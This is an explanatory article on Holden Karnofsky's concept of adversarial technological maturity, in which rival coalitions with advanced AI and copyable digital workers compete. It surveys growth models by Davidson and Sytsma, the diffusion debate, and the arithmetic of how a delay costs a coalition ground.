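# Adversarial technological maturity: hostile competition between groups that hold very advanced technology

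## What the term means and where it comes from

Adversarial technological maturity is a possible future in which rival groups already have very advanced technology and use it against each other. For example, suppose two coalitions of countries both have AI systems that do the work of scientists and engineers. Each can make as many copies of these systems as its computers can run, and can send machines to mine asteroids and, later, to settle other stars. Both already have the technology, so they are not racing to get it. But if one coalition spends five years debating how to divide the solar system fairly, the other can spend those years multiplying its workforce and taking the best resources. Because each knows this about the other, each has a reason to hurry and to consider attacking while the two are still roughly even.

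The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, imagined a point at which digital people (minds like human minds that run on computers) or well-behaved AIs can copy themselves without limit and expand through space. Countries and coalitions might then feel intense pressure to move and multiply as fast as they can, because whoever did so would gain influence over the world. They might try to outgrow one another, go to war, or both. The essay appeared on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, on 14 September 2021.

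A footnote in the Cold Takes essay defines the term more briefly and mildly, as a world where highly advanced technology already exists and coalitions are "vying for influence". That wording would also cover trade and diplomacy. But coalitions vie for influence in any world, and Karnofsky's idea is distinctive because the competition is hostile, with haste and fighting.

Karnofsky specified that the AIs in this scenario are not misaligned, meaning that they do not pursue goals their makers and users did not want. The danger comes from the people who direct them, so a complete technical solution to misalignment would not remove it.

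### The assumptions underneath

The essay comes near the end of *The Most Important Century*, a series of eleven posts in which Karnofsky argued that this century could determine what sort of civilisation spreads through the galaxy. The definition relies heavily on the earlier posts.

The idea starts with PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky used the acronym for AI, whether one system or many, that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. He wanted to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. He thought narrower AI would be enough if it could do the research.

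PASTA is supposed to bring an explosion in productivity through a feedback loop. For most of history, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more resources. *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, a later overview by Karnofsky, gives a toy example. Eight people have eight ideas, each idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5, and food for eight becomes food for 205 (8 × 1.5⁸), who then have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead. AI systems doing research would restore it, because extra resources would again produce extra minds.

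Such an explosion might produce digital people, who would speed it up further. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a particular person that reacts to everything just as the person would. Anyone with the hardware could copy such a mind, or run it perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a brain. A digital person could make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful one. Over the past century the world economy has doubled every few decades, and Karnofsky thought that the ability to copy people could cut this to a year or a month. Digital people could also live wherever computers can run, so they could settle other planets far more easily than biological humans could.

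The last assumption is lock-in, in which a regime or a set of values becomes so firmly fixed that it lasts for a very long time. Governments fall today partly because rulers die and circumstances change. Digital rulers need not age, and whoever controls the software of a virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever, for example, a different party was about to take power. Someone outside could still destroy the server, though perhaps nobody would if it were light-years away. Karnofsky noted that the same technology could protect human rights permanently, but it makes the early distribution of power matter enormously.

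Every step here is open to dispute, and Karnofsky raised some of the doubts himself. Supplements to the series list two weak points, which are how complete the automation has to be and how lock-in would come about. He also wrote that no field of experts studies the question, so his claims neither contradict an expert consensus nor have the support of one. In 2021 he forecast a chance of more than 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Transformative AI means AI that brings about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition of PASTA also doesn't specify how much faster progress becomes. AI that took over all of research and sped it up by only a fifth would meet the definition, but it wouldn't lead to anything like the later steps in the argument.

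A hostile contest could still happen without some of these steps, however. Obedient AIs can play the same part as simulated human minds if nobody learns to make them. If travel to other stars proves impossible, two coalitions with automated research could still fight over the Earth and the solar system. The stakes would then be much smaller, and a losing regime would have fewer places to outlast its enemies.

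### Four transitions, ranked

Karnofsky ranked adversarial technological maturity second worst of four ways the world might enter such a future. The worst is misaligned AI, in which systems with their own objectives expand through space and push aside or wipe out humans and whatever humans value. The second best is negotiation and governance, in which countries plan ahead and settle terms. For instance, each country or each person might have the right to create a certain number of digital people within a certain region of space, subject to human rights protections. The best is reflection, in which the world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decide what they want (the philosopher Toby Ord's "Long Reflection").

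The argument for this order is thin. Karnofsky attached no probabilities or values to the four, introduced his lessons with "if the above ordering is correct", and allowed that there are probably many transitions he hadn't named. He argued that the contest could leave much of the galaxy in a bad state, such as permanent control by a single digital person and that person's copies, partly because faster and less careful parties could quickly outnumber everybody else and determine what happens there. Fear of such a regime could also set off a war whose outcome nobody can predict. In a footnote he conceded that some versions could be worse than misaligned AI, for example if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. This large concession makes the ranking at most a claim about typical cases, because an AI that is indifferent to people might leave a galaxy with nothing of value in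 it, while a ruler who wants victims could leave something worse.

The ranking also mixes two scales. Reflection, negotiation and the hostile contest differ mainly in how well people coordinate, whereas misaligned AI is a technical failure that could happen even in a perfectly united world. The PASTA essay also mentions a conflict among AI systems that have different goals and are only partly controlled by people with goals of their own. The ranking has no category for such a conflict, which would combine the two worst transitions.

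### The race beforehand

Karnofsky chose his terms to distinguish adversarial technological maturity from the race to build advanced AI. He used "competition" for a strategy followed before the technology exists, and "adversarial technological maturity" for a condition of the world afterwards. His footnote describes two ways the strategy could affect the risk. A government might follow it, develop advanced AI long before anyone else, and use its lead wisely enough that the hostile contest never starts. Or a better government might fail to compete, so that the wrong one develops the technology first and the risk goes up. The rest of his essay suggests a third case, in which a country wins narrowly after years of hostile relations, its frightened rival catches up a little later, and the contest begins almost at once.

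Karnofsky also contrasts a "competition" frame with a "caution" frame, and what looks important in one often looks harmful in the other. People in the competition frame care most about which governments, companies or individuals will be making the decisions when the technology arrives, and whether they are authoritarian. They tend to favour moving fast and taking a hard line abroad. People in the caution frame care most about how and when the technology arrives. They want to avoid both misaligned AI and adversarial technological maturity, so they favour more trust between major powers, less money spent on AI research, and no adversarial use of advanced systems unless it proves necessary to prevent something worse.

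Karnofsky took both frames seriously and was unsure which mattered more, but he expected the competition frame to get more attention than it deserved. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an impersonal disaster, people are too confident about who the good guys are, and speeding up one's own side's AI is profitable. These are reasons to distrust the frame's popularity, but they don't show that it is wrong. Karnofsky also acknowledged that the two frames can lead to the same policy, since a cautious person might want to move fast now so that one country has a clear enough lead to slow down later.

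Karnofsky's view of the race has since become more definite. In a summary of a July 2025 interview with him, Robert Wiblin reported that Karnofsky, who had by then joined the AI company Anthropic, strongly rejected the common description of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, a promise that the others will slow down would not be enough to stop every developer, because some of them want to go fast anyway. This does not directly imply anything about the later contest between coalitions that already hold the technology, since they might have quite different reasons to hurry.

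### What "maturity" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" in a much stricter sense than Karnofsky does. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A civilisation at that level could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build both emulations of human brains and entirely artificial minds. In his series, Karnofsky calls a civilisation "technologically mature" if it can start sending spacecraft through the galaxy to build lasting settlements, and his definition of the hostile contest requires only "highly advanced technology".

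The difference affects what advantages one rival can have over another. At Bostrom's ceiling, nobody can gain a lead through invention, because there is hardly anything left to invent. Two coalitions that had both reached it would differ in how much matter, energy and territory they held, and perhaps in how well they used them. Karnofsky's coalitions may still be developing new technology, and while they are, a technological lead can grow. Much of the worry about one side outpacing the other concerns that period, before anybody is mature in the strict sense.

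In his paper, Bostrom also defines an existential risk as one that threatens to cause extinction or to permanently and drastically destroy the potential for desirable development. One of his four classes of existential risk is "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismal and irreversible. A contest that left a permanent tyranny across much of the galaxy would fit that class, even if nobody died in it.

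### Outpacing and attack

Hostile competition can take two forms. A coalition can outpace its rivals without fighting, by inventing faster, copying more workers and claiming more resources, until the others have little power. OpenAI notes in a document on AI and international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The other form is attack. Karnofsky gives the example of a coalition that suspects another of planning a permanent regime and goes to war early to stop it, with weapons whose effects neither side can predict.

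Either route might end in what AI strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. It adds that what is sufficient depends on the time, since technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the winner might have to be safe from every present and future attack. A coalition that gained such an advantage would end the contest, so adversarial technological maturity can exist only while no one has the advantage or if no one can get it.

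The term is hardly used outside Karnofsky's essay. Its only other appearance seems to be in an AI-generated abstract in a bibliographic record of that essay. Karnofsky's later overview discusses much the same worry under the heading "power imbalances". Many people do study parts of the problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade, and calls for early work on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space. An older paper by Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution*, explores how unguided evolution could continue to produce complex, intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating everything people care about. Karnofsky cited it for the longer-run risk, along with a reply by the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that such a process is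 unlikely to eliminate everything people care about.

Security scholars come closest to describing attacks between such groups. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers whether a country might bomb or hack American data centres and chip factories to stop a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before the project could undermine that country's nuclear deterrent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that advanced AI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, for example through cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. The label "arms race" is disputed for today's rivalry. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites the analyst Paul Scharre's objection that AI is a diffuse, general-purpose technology and that military spending on it is growing far too slowly to qualify as an arms race.

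Much of this work concerns the period before technological maturity. The attacker in *The Manhattan Trap* strikes an unfinished project, whereas Karnofsky's coalitions would attack someone who already has the finished technology and can use it to retaliate. Evidence about the first kind of war only partly applies to the second. Work on economic growth, the causes of past wars and the settlement of space is similarly limited, because none of its cases involves a workforce that can copy itself.

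## How fast progress can turn a small lead into a large one

A coalition that hopes to outpace its rivals without fighting has to grow faster than they do for a long time. Ordinary economic growth seldom works this way. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same percentage rate. Latecomers such as Japan and China have grown faster than the leaders because they could adopt what others had already invented. The fear of being outpaced therefore depends on the claim that advanced AI would reverse this pattern, so that being ahead would make a group grow faster.

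### The feedback loops

The shortest feedback loop is in AI research, where AI systems that can do the research help build better systems, which then do it better. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI software becomes twice as efficient, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much research, it will arrive sooner than the last one did, and progress will accelerate into an intelligence explosion. If it takes more than twice as much, each doubling will take longer than the one before, and progress will slow even though AI is doing all the research.

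In another feedback loop, better systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which is used to build better systems. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company grows faster than before.

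The slowest loop, and the one that matters most for the balance between countries, is industrial. It is the old cycle of resources and people that Karnofsky expected AI to restore. With AI and robots doing mental and physical work, a country could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output to invest. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), the most direct treatment of outpacing so far, builds on this loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, his colleagues William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse envisage a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, a coalition one year ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to about ten years of progress at the ordinary rate.

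### How far the loops have started

The best evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research there. It reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

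The estimate is uncertain, however. METR relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR took the trend seriously enough to conclude in its *Review of the "Risks from automated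 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) quoted the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google had released four Gemini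 4 models in five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own. An executive's remark to a newspaper is weaker evidence than a steady index, but both accounts could be true if AI does much of the work while something else, such as the supply of chips, still limits the speed of progress.

Even if METR's estimate is accurate, it implies a modest lead. A company that doubles its pace for a year gains one extra year of progress on a rival that carries on as before, and gains nothing on a rival that speeds up equally. The measurements also concern software, and don't show factories building more factories any faster, which a country would need to outgrow the rest of the world.

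### Why many economists doubt it

Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can replace human labour or only make it more productive. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a modelling study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) assumes that AI can replace people perfectly in every job, but concedes that this assumption is uncommon, since economists usually treat technology as something that works alongside people. If production needs both AI and people, adding only AI brings smaller and smaller gains, and the industrial loop weakens.

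The same problem can arise inside an AI company. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a model that some METR colleagues reject, treats everything researchers do apart from coding as a strict bottleneck. Suppose they spend half their time writing code and half on work that has to grow in step with it, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Even if AI made the coding instant, they could at most double what they get done. A company could therefore write many times more code without a similar increase in progress.

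These bottlenecks may loosen as AI takes over the remaining tasks, so growth won't necessarily stay slow. But the timing is uncertain, because even a few essential tasks that AI hasn't taken over will limit the speed of the whole loop.

### Why accelerating growth widens a gap

Davidson's central argument uses superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises over time. For his charts he gives every country the same curve:

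Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y is the country's output, Y0 is its output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant. On this curve, a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

If k = 0.001 and two isolated economies start at sizes 25 and 20, the larger initially grows by 2.5% a year and the smaller by 2%, a difference of only half a percentage point.

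| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 36 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |

The smaller economy follows the same path ten years late, reaching a size of 25 in year 10, 50 in year 30 and 100 in year 40. As growth speeds up, the same ten-year delay leaves it proportionally further behind. The ratio of the larger economy to the smaller rises from 1.25 to 2 over the first three decades, then more than quintuples in the next nine years.

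In year 40 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe the period before growth runs into some limit. The final gap depends on how fast growth becomes before then. In Davidson's example, the leader starts out 50% larger, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. If both economies eventually double every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, and the leader ends up 128 times as large. But if growth never rose above 10% a year, the same 14-year lead would produce less than a fourfold gap, and the weaker follower could still compete. Davidson thinks much faster growth is plausible and that, near the limits of technology, both mental labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

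### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If all the other countries trade freely with one another, the leader is competing with their combined economy rather than with a single smaller country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all countries began accelerating at the same time and the United States refused to trade, the countries producing the other 75% would outgrow it. The United States also couldn't easily negotiate terms that would let it outgrow the rest of the world, because without trade its share of world output would shrink to insignificance.

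So the argument only works for a country or bloc that already has more than half of the world economy. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could get there. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 72%, or China from around 20% to two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it near half. Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But his figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only about 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if one medium-sized member left or chose to trade with both sides.

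No country is self-sufficient, so a leader that cut off trade would damage its own economy. Making advanced chips takes many essential steps in different countries, and a United States on its own would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has learned. Davidson replies that the damage might fall on everybody. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get a trade deal that preserved its lead. And once economies double every year or even every week, the loss from a short interruption is small compared with the gain from permanent dominance.

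This result depends on both sides suffering equal damage. If the leader starts with 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world, with more suppliers to choose from, loses only one-third of its own, the leader's share drops to about 43% and it is now the one being left behind. Whether a break helps or ruins the leader depends on which essential goods it can't make itself, which can't be read from the size of its economy alone.

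### Can the others copy fast enough?

Davidson takes diffusion, the spread of inventions from the leader to others, far more seriously than the other objections. Followers can buy, copy or steal what the leader had to discover. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, copied and improved on American companies' training techniques for its R1 model. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing power on each answer, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can train their own systems on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

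Commerce would push in the same direction. AI labour is worth most when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and human manual labour, and most of these are outside any one country. Davidson imagines superintelligent American systems instructing workers in Germany on how to convert existing factories there to make advanced robots. Competing American companies would be eager to sell this instruction. The first robots, and the robots they built, would then be in Germany. If Washington banned such sales, American companies would lose enormous revenue and perhaps their customers to China.

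Davidson concludes that a country could prevent diffusion only through a large, well-coordinated effort that made everybody, including itself, poorer for a while. He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the government and the economy. A more likely route is that a bloc of the United States and its allies extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that China leads a bloc with the opposite aim. He is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep the leader's share below 90%.

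Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks Davidson greatly overrates copying. Ordinary leaking, spying and reverse engineering happen at a human pace. If one country advances at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere will still need months or years to buy its new product, learn how it works and start making something similar, and by then the product will be obsolete. Spying might also get harder. Once AI systems do all the sensitive research, there will be no human employees to bribe, and the leader could probably stop its AIs from leaking more easily than it could silence an entire industry.

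Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing something 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with more clues. The two were picturing different situations. Kokotajlo was thinking of a period of months or years in which only one country has superintelligence, while Davidson was thinking of one in which the others have AI that is nearly as good, or can rent the leader's. Davidson granted that if software were improving extremely fast, being six months behind could be like having a thousandth as many researchers, who were also slower and less able. But he expected the rapid software progress to end eventually, after which the others would catch up in AI. If the industrial build-up still had years to go, they could catch up in industry too.

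This makes how fast industry can grow more important than how fast software improves. A six-month lead in AI is decisive if robots and factories can multiply enough in that time to give the leader most of the world's useful physical capital. If the build-up takes ten years, the same lead may hardly matter. Neither man has strong evidence about which timescale is closer to the truth. Chip factories and power stations now take years to build, which supports Davidson's view at least for the early stages.

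A leader could also try to keep its inventions to itself from the start. Kokotajlo made this argument in 2019, and critics answered that a project which refuses to sell its technology earns less, so it will fall behind competitors who sell theirs and reinvest the money. He partly agreed, since in a fast-growing economy last year's rich investors might be too poor to fund this year's leading project. But a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole booming economy to fund a secret project, which could use every public discovery as well as its own. The competitors in Karnofsky's scenario are coalitions of countries, which can raise money through taxes.

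It also matters who owns the new industry. The German government could tax or seize robots on German soil, but American companies might own them and take most of the profit. Kokotajlo compared this to the mines, railways and factories that Europeans built in their colonies, which did not make the colonies powerful. Davidson found the analogy chilling and left the question open. Still, a follower that hosts part of the new economy is much harder to exclude from it than one that hosts none.

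A single company would find it easier than a country to keep secrets, since it can refuse any sale that would help its rivals, but it would start with far less capital. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company had somehow acquired $1 trillion of it, and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its capital would need to double every month to overtake everybody else's, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. He estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fail. He later added that he should have started counting after the burst in software progress, when the company's AI would be far more capable, and that this made the scenario more plausible.

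### The danger of setting a precedent

Davidson's remaining objection is that part of the winning bloc could then leave the rest behind. If 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that prevents anyone from outgrowing the others.

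Davidson gives several reasons why the rule might fail. People stage coups even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. AI might let members make binding promises never to split. He puts more weight on two other possibilities. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, or the leader might be a single country whose government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away. This last possibility depends on the government staying stronger than its richest citizens. If a handful of companies came to own nearly all the AI and robots, the government might not be able to stop them from leaving.

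The precedent suggests that when a coalition has just outgrown its enemies, hostile competition could start again among the members who know exactly how it did so.

### A model that allows for catching up

Davidson's curve doesn't include copying, which he discusses only in words. Sytsma put fast progress, which widens a lead, and copying, which narrows it, into one set of equations to find out which effect is stronger. He was looking for a "decisive economic advantage", a situation in which an early lead helps the leader extend it and the follower can no longer restore the balance on any timescale that matters. This doesn't require military superiority, and Sytsma adds that it doesn't amount to control over anybody.

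The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy. There is also a hardware gap, h, for chips, data centres and energy, and in some versions a gap in ordinary capital. All are logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality. The leader begins with a head start lasting between 3 and 24 months, which then fades. In the simplest case, with plenty of hardware and investment that responds quickly, the gaps afterwards change like this:

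dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

The two λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λx means copying closes the technology gap; at −0.14, half of it disappears in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, by producing data and experience. ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

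A lead fades only if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz is greater than β·ρ. Suppose copying would shrink the technology gap by 15% a year and the deployment gap by 20%, so that λx·λz is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.1, β·ρ is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, β·ρ is 0.04 and the lead grows, even though either gap would close on its own. A lead can therefore sustain itself without an intelligence explosion. In this example, though, the gaps eventually grow by less than 3% a year, which is far from overwhelming dominance.

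Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which could help the follower. But the leader's higher income buys more chips and power, which allow wider use. Wider use improves the technology and raises income again. If this cycle is strong enough, the shortage protects the leader, because the follower can't afford the same investment.

Sytsma had little evidence for many of these numbers, so he ran 4,000 simulations with random values from wide ranges. Depending on the assumed head start and speed of investment, the blocs converged in 20 to 24% of runs, and the leader reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years in 39 to 62%. To open a gap that large, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The remaining runs also counted as divergent, but their average gap after 20 years was only 1.3-fold, which many governments would regard as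 an unwelcome trend rather than a defeat. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs diverged.

The hundredfold cases took about ten years on average to get that far, and 96% of them included an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82, 80 depended on the cycle of income and hardware, and two on learning from use alone.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his parameters, so they are not real-world probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about 62% of runs. With his other ranges, a positive λx always makes the lead grow, so most of the divergence follows from the range he chose for λx. If that range had stopped at 0.10, λx would have been positive in only a quarter of runs. The upper limit of 0.50 comes from an estimate of how much automated research could speed up software, combined with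 his assumptions that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. He says the ranges for β and ρ have no empirical precedent.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these, or nearly four in five, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, 82 did, or about one in eighteen. So the model gives little support to the idea that ordinary reinvestment would turn a small lead into an enormous one, and a good deal of support to the idea that self-reinforcing research would. However, some of the leads weren't small, since the longest and strongest head starts let the leader get about seven times ahead in a single dimension before the feedback took over.

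Sytsma also assumed that copying closes the same fraction of a gap each year, however large the gap. He notes that if followers copied harder as they fell further behind, fewer runs would diverge, and gaps that would have grown without limit would instead become very large but stay finite. Kokotajlo's argument implies the opposite, that copying would become less effective as the leader sped up.

### Stopping a lead late

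Sytsma then compared two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, to slow its research and hardware build-up. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Of the runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap by year 20, the table gives the percentage in which each policy prevented it.

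| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

During an intelligence explosion, even strong denial usually failed, and when it did, it delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year. The policies mainly limit the use of AI and the supply of hardware, while the growth comes from research that improves itself. Starting earlier helped, but strong denial still succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Without an explosion, denial worked well because it disrupted several parts of the cycle at once, although this result comes from only about 82 runs.

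Sytsma models denial by changing the numbers in the equations once the gap reaches five to one, and the follower gives up nothing to achieve it. In practice, a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income might not be able to shut that rival out of chip supply chains, especially if the rival controls most of them. The results are therefore better evidence about when denial would be worthwhile than about whether a trailing bloc could carry it out.

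The model also leaves out force and alliances. Its follower can't join with a third country to overtake the leader, or bomb the leader's data centres while the two are nearly equal, and its leader can't use its growing wealth to threaten anyone. Davidson set military reactions aside too, though in a hostile contest both sides would have the most reason to consider them while the gap was still small.

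## How unlimited copying and unclaimed space reward haste

Countries get new workers slowly. Children take about twenty years to grow up and train, and a government that wants migrants has to persuade them to come. A coalition with digital people or equally capable AI can copy a trained worker as soon as it has a computer to run the copy. It can also choose to copy only its most talented workers, since copying its best engineer costs no more than copying its worst.

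### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose two coalitions each start with a million digital workers. One doubles its workforce every month and the other every two months. After a year, the first has about 4.1 billion workers, 64 times as many as the second, which has 64 million. The slower coalition has still grown faster than any human population ever has. After another year, the gap is more than 4,000-fold.

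A pause can do the same damage. Suppose both coalitions can double every month, but one stops for six months to decide what rights the copies should have. When it starts again with its million workers, its rival has 64 million. The ratio stays at 64 to 1 for as long as both keep doubling monthly. How much a pause sets a coalition back depends on how fast its rival grows. A country that stands still for six months loses about 1.5% of its relative size if its rival is growing by 3% a year, about 30% if the rival doubles every year, and more than 98% if it doubles every month. If both pause together, neither loses any ground.

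When workers can be copied, a delay can leave a coalition far behind, but the gap need not be permanent. If each coalition has its own territory, which can support at most a billion workers, the one that never paused fills its territory in ten months and the other in sixteen. They end up equal, although the one that paused was dangerously weak until it caught up. If they instead mine the same unclaimed asteroids, each in proportion to its workforce, the coalition that paused has only about 1.5% of the asteroids by the time they run out. It can then get more only by trade or by force, so its loss may be permanent.

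### What limits the copying

Nobody has shown that a whole workforce could double every month. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an essay on AI and growth, estimates that the number of AI models people can run grows 25-fold a year, while human research capacity grows about 5%. At that rate, the number of models would double every two and a half months. But chip factories don't produce 25 times as many chips each year, so much of the increase has to come from software that needs less computing power per model. When those efficiency gains run out, a coalition can add workers only as fast as it can build hardware for them.

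Chips are the largest part of that hardware. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the five-year cost of a one-gigawatt data centre on the electricity grid at $37.6 billion, including $25.6 billion for computing equipment. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks this is less of an obstacle than it looks, because an automated economy can make chips and robots like anything else. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labour were free, according to the summary of his interview in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*.

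Binder's article in AI Frontiers also gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker and, by working around the clock, could earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. An economy would need much longer to double its robots, because it also has to build the factories, and nobody will pay $30 an hour for robots' work once they are plentiful. *The Industrial Explosion*, another Forethought study, says that the number of robots in the world last doubled over six years, and that it might double in about a year with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. At that rate, a six-month pause might at first reduce a coalition's relative size by closer to 30% than 98%.

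Energy sets a firmer limit. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* uses this example to show that an economy running on such panels can't grow faster than the panels can reproduce, even if everything else is free. The panels would double in about seven days if all their output went into making more panels, or in about fourteen if half went to other uses. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robots and found that it could double in weeks.

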